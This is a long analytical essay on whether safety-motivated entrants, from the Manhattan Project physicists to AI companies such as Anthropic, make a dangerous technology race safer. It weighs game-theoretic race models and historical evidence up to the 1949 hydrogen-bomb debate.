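# Joining a dangerous technology race in order to make it safer: the track record

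## The argument for joining the race, and how to test it

Since the 1930s, people who considered a technology dangerous have several times set out to build it themselves. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb worked on an American one. Virologists have made viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to prepare for a pandemic. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, warned that AI could end in catastrophe and started companies to develop it. Each group used much the same reasoning: the technology was coming whatever they did, and it would do less harm if careful people helped develop it.

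A safety-motivated entrant is a person or organisation that acts on this reasoning and starts building a technology it considers dangerous, mainly to make the outcome safer. A race is a situation in which several actors each try to develop a technology before the others and can gain speed by taking less care. The frontier means both the most capable systems at a given time and the organisations that build them. If the reasoning is right, a worried expert who stays out leaves the technology to people who worry less, but if it is wrong, the entrant has added a competitor to a race that was already too fast, while believing it did the right thing.

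### Five premises

The argument for joining has five steps, and a critic can reject it by denying any one of them. The first is that the technology will be built whether or not the entrant joins. The second is that who builds it affects how dangerous it is. The third is that influencing the outcome requires being at the frontier. The fourth is that the entrant will stay careful once it gets there. The fifth is that these gains outweigh the harm of acceleration, which means making a capability arrive sooner, either by building it or by causing rivals to move faster.

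The claim that a technology is "coming anyway" can mean that somebody would build it eventually, which is true of most things that are physically possible and worth money to someone. It can also mean that a particular rival would build it at about the same time. Only the second meaning gives much support to joining the race, because if the technology would otherwise arrive fifteen years later, people would have those fifteen years to prepare for it.

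Some economic theory supports the second reading for AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. One firm's refusal to join would therefore not end such a race.

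Other writers deny that rivals are bound to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the usual view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. They argue in part that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. On their account, the rival who is "coming anyway" may be coming partly because of the entrant. Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *The Selfish Moratorium*, hold that under some conditions a country would serve its own interest by joining a moratorium. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, make a similar argument about the supposed race between the United States and China. Much of this dispute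 concerns countries, however, and does not settle whether others would have filled the gap within months if a given company had never existed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies heavily on the second premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds of AI causing harm. Whether a system helps somebody make a biological weapon depends, he says, on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. This is plausible, but it assumes that somebody knows how to train and inspect a system well enough to keep it under control. If the danger lies mainly in the technology, and no builder yet has a method for controlling it, changing the builder does little to reduce the danger.

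In its March 2023 statement of "core views", Anthropic gave one reason why influencing AI development should require building AI. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, so researchers who want to make the large ones safe need to work on them directly, inside an organisation that can afford to train them. The company admitted that this research might itself speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying obsolete models.

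Amodei's essay gives a second answer, which he calls the race to the top. He claims that a careful, successful company leads its rivals to match its safety practices, and says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, the company publishes technical methods that competitors take up, shares analyses of risk that improve public oversight, and competes for staff. Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This mechanism is specific enough to check, since it predicts that rivals change their conduct because they have lost people.

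On the fourth premise, Amodei says he believes that safe AI is possible, and promises that if the company came to believe otherwise, "we would stop." An outsider can't easily judge how much to trust that promise. By then the company will have investors, customers and thousands of employees whose savings depend on it continuing, and the company itself would decide whether the time to stop had come.

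Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." A footnote adds that the method still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. So being ahead is the strategy's main source of both influence and harm, and an entrant cannot increase one without increasing the other. Amodei judges that Anthropic's record vindicates this tradeoff, despite "many mistakes."

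### A believer's doubts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years studying risks from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 and published his reasons for and against the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The essay is useful because he accepts most of the critics' premises. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction.

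His case for joining is that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do certain things. It can test its own strongest models for danger and publish the results, set an example in how to evaluate them, lend its credibility to regulation, and put large numbers of AI systems to work on safety research when the time comes. He also specifically wanted to help write the document that specifies how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. But he adds that the comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise have been doing, which defenders of entry often leave out. Some of that would have been safety work elsewhere.

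Carlsmith's reasons against joining include Anthropic's contribution to racing and to shorter timelines, the concentration of the field's safety talent in one firm, and the pressure on employees to soften what they tell the public. Salary, shares and colleagues who all believe roughly the same thing may bias a person's judgement. Hiring people well known for worrying about AI can bring a company more trust than it deserves. Carlsmith also distrusts any story in which Anthropic does good by taking steps that would cripple it commercially. He writes that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would.

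That leaves the first premise. Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, justify the present risk. In his view, the only viable justification for building it appeals to "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways," so without a determined rival, nothing would justify building it. He still does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors say they would push ahead regardless, and restraint cannot serve as a signal to people who have said they will ignore it.

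### A break-even condition

The premises trade off against one another, as a little algebra shows. Suppose that only the probability of a catastrophe matters. Let rO be that probability if others lead the race, rE the probability if the entrant leads, and q the chance that the entrant leads. If the entrant does not lead, its example may still improve the leaders' practices, so let n be the resulting reduction in their risk. Let a be the risk that entry adds by using up time, whoever leads.

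Without the entrant the risk is rO. With the entrant it is q·rE + (1 − q)(rO − n) + a. Entry makes the world safer when the second quantity is smaller than the first, that is, when

q(rO − rE) + (1 − q)n > a.

The left side is the sum of the two gains, from leading carefully and from being copied. The right side is the risk added by lost time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the entrant has a one-in-four chance of leading (q = 0.25), that the risk is 0.20 under other leaders and 0.12 under the entrant, and that copied practices lower the others' risk by 0.01. The gain from leading is then 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 and the gain from being copied is 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075, for a total of 0.0275. If lost time adds 0.02, entry lowers total risk slightly, from 0.20 to 0.1925. If it adds 0.04, entry raises total risk to 0.2125, even though the entrant is just as careful, well-meaning and influential.

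Small changes in the other terms matter just as much. If competition lowers the entrant's standards until its risk is 0.18 instead of 0.12, the total gain drops to 0.0125, and an entry that was worthwhile at a = 0.02 no longer is. An entrant with no chance of leading contributes only the copying term, here 0.01. The entrant also usually estimates rE itself, and it has good reason to think itself careful. Several entrants may each join because this calculation favours it, though none of them counted the combined a from all their entries.

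*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to estimate the size of a. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and calculates how much an extra month would reduce the danger by letting safety knowledge build up. In a scenario where racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, one more month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If the hazard is scaled down to a starting risk of 20 percent, the reduction is roughly one point a month. On that rough conversion, a = 0.02 means two months lost and a = 0.04 means four. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and under some of the assumptions the paper considers, an extra month has zero or negative value.

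It also matters when the time is lost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own and so gave safety researchers little to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, acceleration does less harm early than late. This partly defends a company that sped up development in 2023, but it is also a reason to judge the same company more harshly for doing so in 2026. Early acceleration may still bring the critical period forward.

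In addition to the lost months, a race would draw resources away from safety research and encourage secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

### The race model

The break-even condition treats rE as a fact about the entrant, but it may depend partly on the race, as it does in the well-known model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a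 disaster, which is equally bad for everybody.

The remaining factor is enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's own enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while one with enmity 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader 0.3 ahead. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is the leader's safety level multiplied by (1 − enmity). To win, it must undercut, choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's, and its payoff is then at most that lower level. Undercutting does not pay so long as

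leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity,

with a ceiling of 1. This is the most safety the leader can afford without provoking the runner-up, and it is what the leader chooses in equilibrium, the state in which neither team gains by changing course alone. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At enmity 0.5 the same lead allows 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader is equally capable in both cases and wants a safe outcome equally badly. Only the runner-up's attitude has changed.

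Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with enmity 0.5, and a new team arrives only 0.1 behind the leader. If the newcomer also has enmity 0.5, the level of safety the leader can maintain drops from 0.6 to 0.2. If the newcomer was founded out of deep distrust of the leader and has enmity 1, it drops to 0.1. An entrant therefore adds the most pressure when it is close behind the leader and distrusts it. Many safety-motivated entrants set out to be in this position, because they enter out of distrust of the leader and hope to gain influence by being close to the frontier.

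More teams usually make matters worse. So, more surprisingly, does more information. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it cuts fewer. When every team can see that the contest is close, the leader has to respond by cutting corners too. But extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Open information can also be safer than private information when enmity between the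 teams is low.

The model leaves out the best part of the entrant's case. All its teams value safety equally, so a careful team has no careless rival to displace. Teams also cannot copy a better practice. In terms of the break-even condition, the model describes how competition raises a and lowers rE, and it sets n to zero.

### Models that change or reverse the result

Later work has overturned parts of this picture. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the structure but added luck. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is infinite, the better performer always wins, and they recover the lead-divided-by-enmity rule exactly. When it is lower, open information becomes safer than private information. In the case they plot, with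 enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. A leader that might still lose through bad luck gains less by cutting corners, and both sides take more care. The alarming prediction about a close rival therefore applies to races in which a small lead nearly always determines the winner.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide over time whether to deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is slightly behind because it can win only by being reckless. Drawing level reduces the shared risk by giving it a decent chance of winning without being reckless. On this account, a distrustful entrant is most dangerous when it has nearly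 caught up, and reaching the frontier may reduce the danger. In the same model, a race to the top may achieve less than intended, because making the riskiest versions of a technology safer can tempt competitors who were holding back to deploy them, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to a formal defence of careful entry. In their model too, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Yet a firm that can credibly commit to caution induces its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project can leave everyone better off in some environments. Credible commitment is easier for a government laboratory, which can have safety written into its budget, than for a private company, which must keep persuading investors. Gan finds less benefit in setting an example. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would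 be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds everybody.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a bounded level of risk. If news of a stop travels slowly, or each believes the other may never stop, both may race until disaster. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but doubted that anybody could enforce such an agreement. Both men were describing a coordination problem, and another frontier laboratory would add a party whose stopping the others would have to verify.

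*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. It paired volunteers in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves increased the player's chance of a personal setback. The preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not change how often people played unsafe, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. But across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high when the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks, although that effect was statistically fragile. These findings were exploratory, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so they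 are weak evidence about races where a catastrophe would be shared. They do make it more plausible that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, though a race to the top requires safe behaviour to spread too.

In theory, therefore, joining the race could make it either safer or more dangerous. The outcome depends on how decisive a small lead is, whether the entrant can make binding commitments, and whether rivals imitate good conduct as readily as bad.

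### Four questions, and how far the evidence can answer them

We can use history to answer cruder questions that bear on q and rE, though not to assign them values. Four of these questions apply to every case, from the atomic bomb to the AI companies.

1. Was the feared rival real and close?
2. Did entry speed the technology up?
3. Did the entrants keep control of what they built, and keep their commitments?
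4. Did others adopt their practices, and because of them?

The first tests the "coming anyway" claim. If the rival was imaginary or years behind, rO was lower than the entrant believed, or at least the danger was further off. The second concerns a. The third concerns rE, since a careful founder who loses control to a general, a parent company or a board of investors no longer determines how careful the project is. The fourth concerns n, and its last four words matter most, because two companies may adopt the same safeguard either when one persuades the other or when a regulator or a public scandal pushes both.

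Any pattern across these cases is suggestive at best, because there are few of them and they differ in important ways. They include a secret wartime weapons programme run under a government, an encryption program that anybody can download and nobody oversees, and AI companies that sell to the public and need enormous sums of outside money.

No one can observe what would have happened if the entrant had stayed out. Historians can sometimes estimate it from captured documents that show how far a rival had got, or from a competitor's own records of why it changed its plans. More often they have only the order of events and the recollections of people with reputations to protect. Carlsmith's caveat applies strongly here, because the talented people who joined a project would have worked on something else without it.

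The last difficulty is identifying an entrant's motives. A safety-motivated entrant, by definition, enters mainly to make the outcome safer, but founders may also want scientific glory, money, victory in a war or a cure for disease. Amodei writes that he came to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, and that he grew more worried about its dangers afterwards. Carlsmith notes that "other people will build it anyway" can also serve as cover for wanting to be part of the action. An outsider can rarely tell these motives apart while they all lead to the same choices. They lead to different choices when the original danger recedes or when caution requires sacrifices, and what entrants did at those moments is better evidence of their motives than anything they wrote when they joined the race.

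## The Manhattan Project: building the bomb for fear of a German one

Many of the physicists who pressed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were refugees from fascist Europe. They wanted a bomb because they thought Hitler might get one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the American bombs were finished, and had never made a serious attempt to build its own. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious programme either.

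### Secrecy first

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, realised that if a neutron (an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus) struck a nucleus and released two more, those two could strike two further nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction that would give off enormous energy. He did not know whether any element behaved like this. Before proposing to build anything, he patented the idea to have some control over it and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

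Szilárd also wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilárd's British colleagues received this proposal coolly. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

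In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Szilárd, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself thought they should prepare for the worst.

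Fermi gave way when his colleagues outvoted him, and in the spring of 1939 Szilárd's circle proposed a pact. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them. Instead, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and several American laboratories agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

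Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris had just shown that fission releases neutrons, refused to join the secrecy pact. He disliked secrecy on principle and needed to publish first to attract money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as he could tell, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory already had his result, so there seemed little left to hide. Joliot's team, like Fermi, assumed that laboratories everywhere were trying to make the same measurement and would do it anyway, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

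In April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments, and official research began in both countries. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt at secrecy worked. By June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting on his own initiative, used a minor committee post to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks American physicists were censoring the whole subject with no government involvement.

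Szilárd and a senior colleague had already persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement showing that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. German physicists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Even so, withholding the measurement probably did more to hinder a German bomb than building the American bomb did, since the Americans finished theirs two months after Germany had surrendered.

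### From a letter to a full programme

Szilárd also looked for government support. He helped write the letter that Einstein (1939) signed on 2 August, which warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry. The letter asked for a trusted person to keep the administration in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and help in finding funds, partly from private donors. These requests were more modest than the call for the Manhattan Project that popular accounts often describe. Its evidence about Germany was that the Germans had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines they had seized, and that a Berlin institute with a connection to a senior official was repeating American experiments. The letter reached Roosevelt only in October (Library of Congress, 2020) and led to a committee that Weart describes as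 all but inactive.

Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, did more to get a bomb built. In a memorandum of March 1940, while working in Britain, they calculated that about a pound of separated uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most readily, would explode with the force of a thousand tons of dynamite. A bomb needed far more uranium than that, but they were right that it need not weigh many tons.

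Their strategic argument is an early and unusually candid case for joining a race. They had no information that Germany was working on such a weapon, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had seen how to make one. But the underlying science was public, no shelter would protect against the bomb, and the best response was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Since production would take months at least, waiting for proof of a German bomb would mean starting too late. They concluded that Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to attack anybody with the bomb. They doubted that Britain could properly use it, because it would kill so many civilians.

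The British government gave the question to a group of scientists known as the MAUD Committee. Its members wrote in their 1941 report that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced that an effective bomb was possible. They estimated that it would need about ten kilograms of uranium, and thought that one small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in roughly two years.

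American physicists had been slower to see the military use of fission. Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the early pressure for secrecy and government money largely to a small group of foreign-born scientists around Szilárd. By May 1941 some Americans were also pushing, and a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton, in its *Report of the Uranium Committee*, called for a much more intense effort over the next six months. But the British findings made the American programme "turn the corner," according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, because they offered a specific plan from scientists whom Roosevelt's advisers trusted. Roosevelt approved a full effort in October 1941. A month later, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in warfare within a few years.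 In 1942 the army took charge, under General Leslie Groves.

### What the Germans decided, and when the Allies knew

In June 1942 Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop fission bombs on the United States in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) quotes the memo in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* and points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton correctly assumed that German scientists were as able and well informed as his own, but wrongly assumed that they would make the same decision. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for speeding up his own programme.

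At almost the same time, the Germans decided not to prioritize a bomb. They judged that it would take an immense effort that they could not spare the resources for, and that nobody else was likely to succeed during the war either. They continued modest research on reactors. After the war, British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists discussing Hiroshima, and the London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* takes the recordings as further evidence that they had wanted a reactor, not a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, had apparently thought a bomb was not feasible.

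The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to trace and there was no sign of industrial plant on the necessary scale. In January 1944 Groves replied that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he could not treat the conclusion as final while any real possibility of error remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same men that it *had* been in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have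 one soon. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the spring of 1945.

Wellerstein judges that Germany and the United States were in similar positions up to 1942, and that the fear of a German bomb was arguably warranted until then. Germany then dropped out of the race while the American programme continued, and for at least a year nobody on the Allied side had good grounds for thinking Germany had stopped. The Allies had good grounds from the end of 1943, but a commander could still dismiss them by demanding certainty, because no amount of searching can prove that a secret programme does not exist.

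### After the German threat had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, is the only scientist known to have left because there was no German bomb to deter. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat (1985) says that Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with him, wrote in The New York Review of Books (2005) that Rotblat left because of the intelligence about Germany, not because of Groves's remark. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's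 account of them, "but no less noble."

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. Security officers confronted his superior with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never heard his actual reason, which might have made them reconsider their own position.

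Rotblat later asked why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and would discuss its use after the test. Some believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide. This is one man's recollection, published forty years after the events, and he had a strong view of the matter, but the motives he lists are all plausible. None of them depended on Germany, so they still applied once the fear of a German bomb was gone.

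The purpose of the bomb had also changed. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb on Japan instead of Germany. Frisch and Peierls had argued for a deterrent against another nuclear power, but by 1945 the United States was preparing a first strike against a country without nuclear weapons. Wellerstein argues that Szilárd, an early enthusiast, became an opponent because the project's goal had changed, not his principles.

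The most organised dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck, whose leading members included Szilárd, sent Stimson the Franck Report. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States the world's trust and start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. By then Stimson's advisory committee had recommended using it on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration and replied on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions. The advisory committee kept to its recommendation.

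In July Szilárd collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. He sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. The order to attack had gone out a week earlier, Truman was abroad, and he probably never saw the petition.

Neither document changed the decision, partly because the military was in control. Groves controlled who could speak to whom, and the dissenters could address the President only through the people they disagreed with. But some of the most influential scientists favoured using the bomb. The scientists had joined to stop Hitler without agreeing on what should happen if he turned out not to have a bomb, and when the question arose they disagreed. Dissent was strongest in Chicago, where the main work was finished, and weakest in Los Alamos, where people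 were working as hard as they could towards the first test.

### Spies, and what the Soviet Union copied

The project also failed to keep its secrets. Groves's security forces read letters and listened to telephone calls, yet, as Wellerstein recounts in *Why spy?*, they caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Investigators and historians have since identified at least four who were there during the war: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. Seborer was identified only in 2019, by the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes. Fuchs was a committed Communist. Hall, who was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets, said decades later that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Wellerstein distrusts this explanation as hindsight. If that was his motive at the time, Hall helped arm the Soviet Union because he thought it would make the world safer.

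No rival adopted the restraint that Szilárd and Franck had asked for. The Soviet Union's first bomb closely followed the design of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Some American officials had expected it to take a decade. Estimates of how much the spies contributed vary. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which would mean they saved it two or three years. The Soviet Union had capable physicists of its own, and they had learned the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work, from Hiroshima.

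### Was it a race at all?

The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars at the time, and some half a million people worked on it. In its most expensive year it took 0.4 percent of American national income, according to a 2009 study by Deborah Stine. *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay by the catastrophic-risk researcher Haydn Belfield, cites that figure and makes the best-known case against the scientists' decision to build the bomb. It presents the project and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as examples of good people racing a rival who was not racing them.

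The argument is that no other country had a serious bomb programme during the war, so the United States was not in a race. The American bomb did not deter Hitler and did not need to. The government would not have spent so much unless leading scientists had pressed for it and volunteered to do the work, and it would have found the spending much harder to justify in peacetime. Their involvement therefore mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. A bomb that first appeared in the mid-1950s would have arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. Einstein came to regard signing the letter as a great mistake, although he added that the danger of a German bomb gave it some justification.

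Belfield concedes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante," given what they knew at the time. Some readers thought the concession should carry more weight. One replied that the essay suffered from hindsight bias, since a decision under uncertainty has to account for the worst outcomes, including a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. Another suggested that the two countries had been in a race until 1942, and that the lesson is to keep checking whether a race is still on. Belfield answered that the race had never been intense. Rotblat, who left the project and later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, wrote that he could not promise to behave differently if a similar situation arose.

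The defenders have the stronger argument about the decision to start. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany was at war and had seized uranium mines, and it had excellent physicists. Given a moderate chance that such a country was building a bomb, starting a programme in 1941 was reasonable, even though the guess was wrong. Continuing it through 1944 whatever the evidence is much harder to defend.

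The claim about acceleration also depends on what other countries would have done. Britain wanted a bomb before the United States was committed to one, and it tested its own in 1952, after learning a great deal from the wartime collaboration. Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions by 1940, and Stalin had a small programme under way by 1943, but he began a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that without spying the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. That estimate still assumes the proof that a bomb was possible and the alarm that led Stalin to fund one. Without those, the Soviet bomb would presumably have come later still. If nobody else had built one first, the world would have had at least six or seven more years without nuclear weapons.

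But even if the United States had fought the war without a bomb, it would still have had the MAUD report, rich laboratories and, from about 1947, a hostile Soviet Union. It could have started then and finished in the early 1950s, or sooner. Belfield's estimate of "perhaps" a decade is therefore a conjecture, and a delay of only a few years would also fit the evidence. It is equally uncertain whether the delay would have been used well, since two hostile powers might have acquired the bomb at about the same time without having seen what it did to a city.

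Whatever the true figure, gathering intelligence on Germany's atomic work was a cheaper precaution. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls had advised the British to look for activity at the Czech uranium mines and German purchases of uranium abroad, and to find out the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich professor who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. Groves did not set up a dedicated unit to gather intelligence on the enemy's atomic work until late 1943, more than a year after the Germans had decided against building a bomb.

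## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap: joining a second time

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, chiefly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had been working on the idea since 1942. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1982 how Lewis Strauss began pushing for the weapon that October. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and he wanted a commitment comparable to the Manhattan Project. This time the rival plainly existed, and the physicists knew what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

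### The committee that said no

The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed a crash programme in their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They were not against nuclear weapons, and in the same report they asked for more work on tactical atomic bombs and for studies of how to produce more fissionable material.

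They gave technical reasons first. Calculations could never settle whether a hydrogen bomb would work, so the only way to find out was to build and test one. They still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once a design ignited, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone liked. They expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with a damage area of hundreds of square miles, which would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians.

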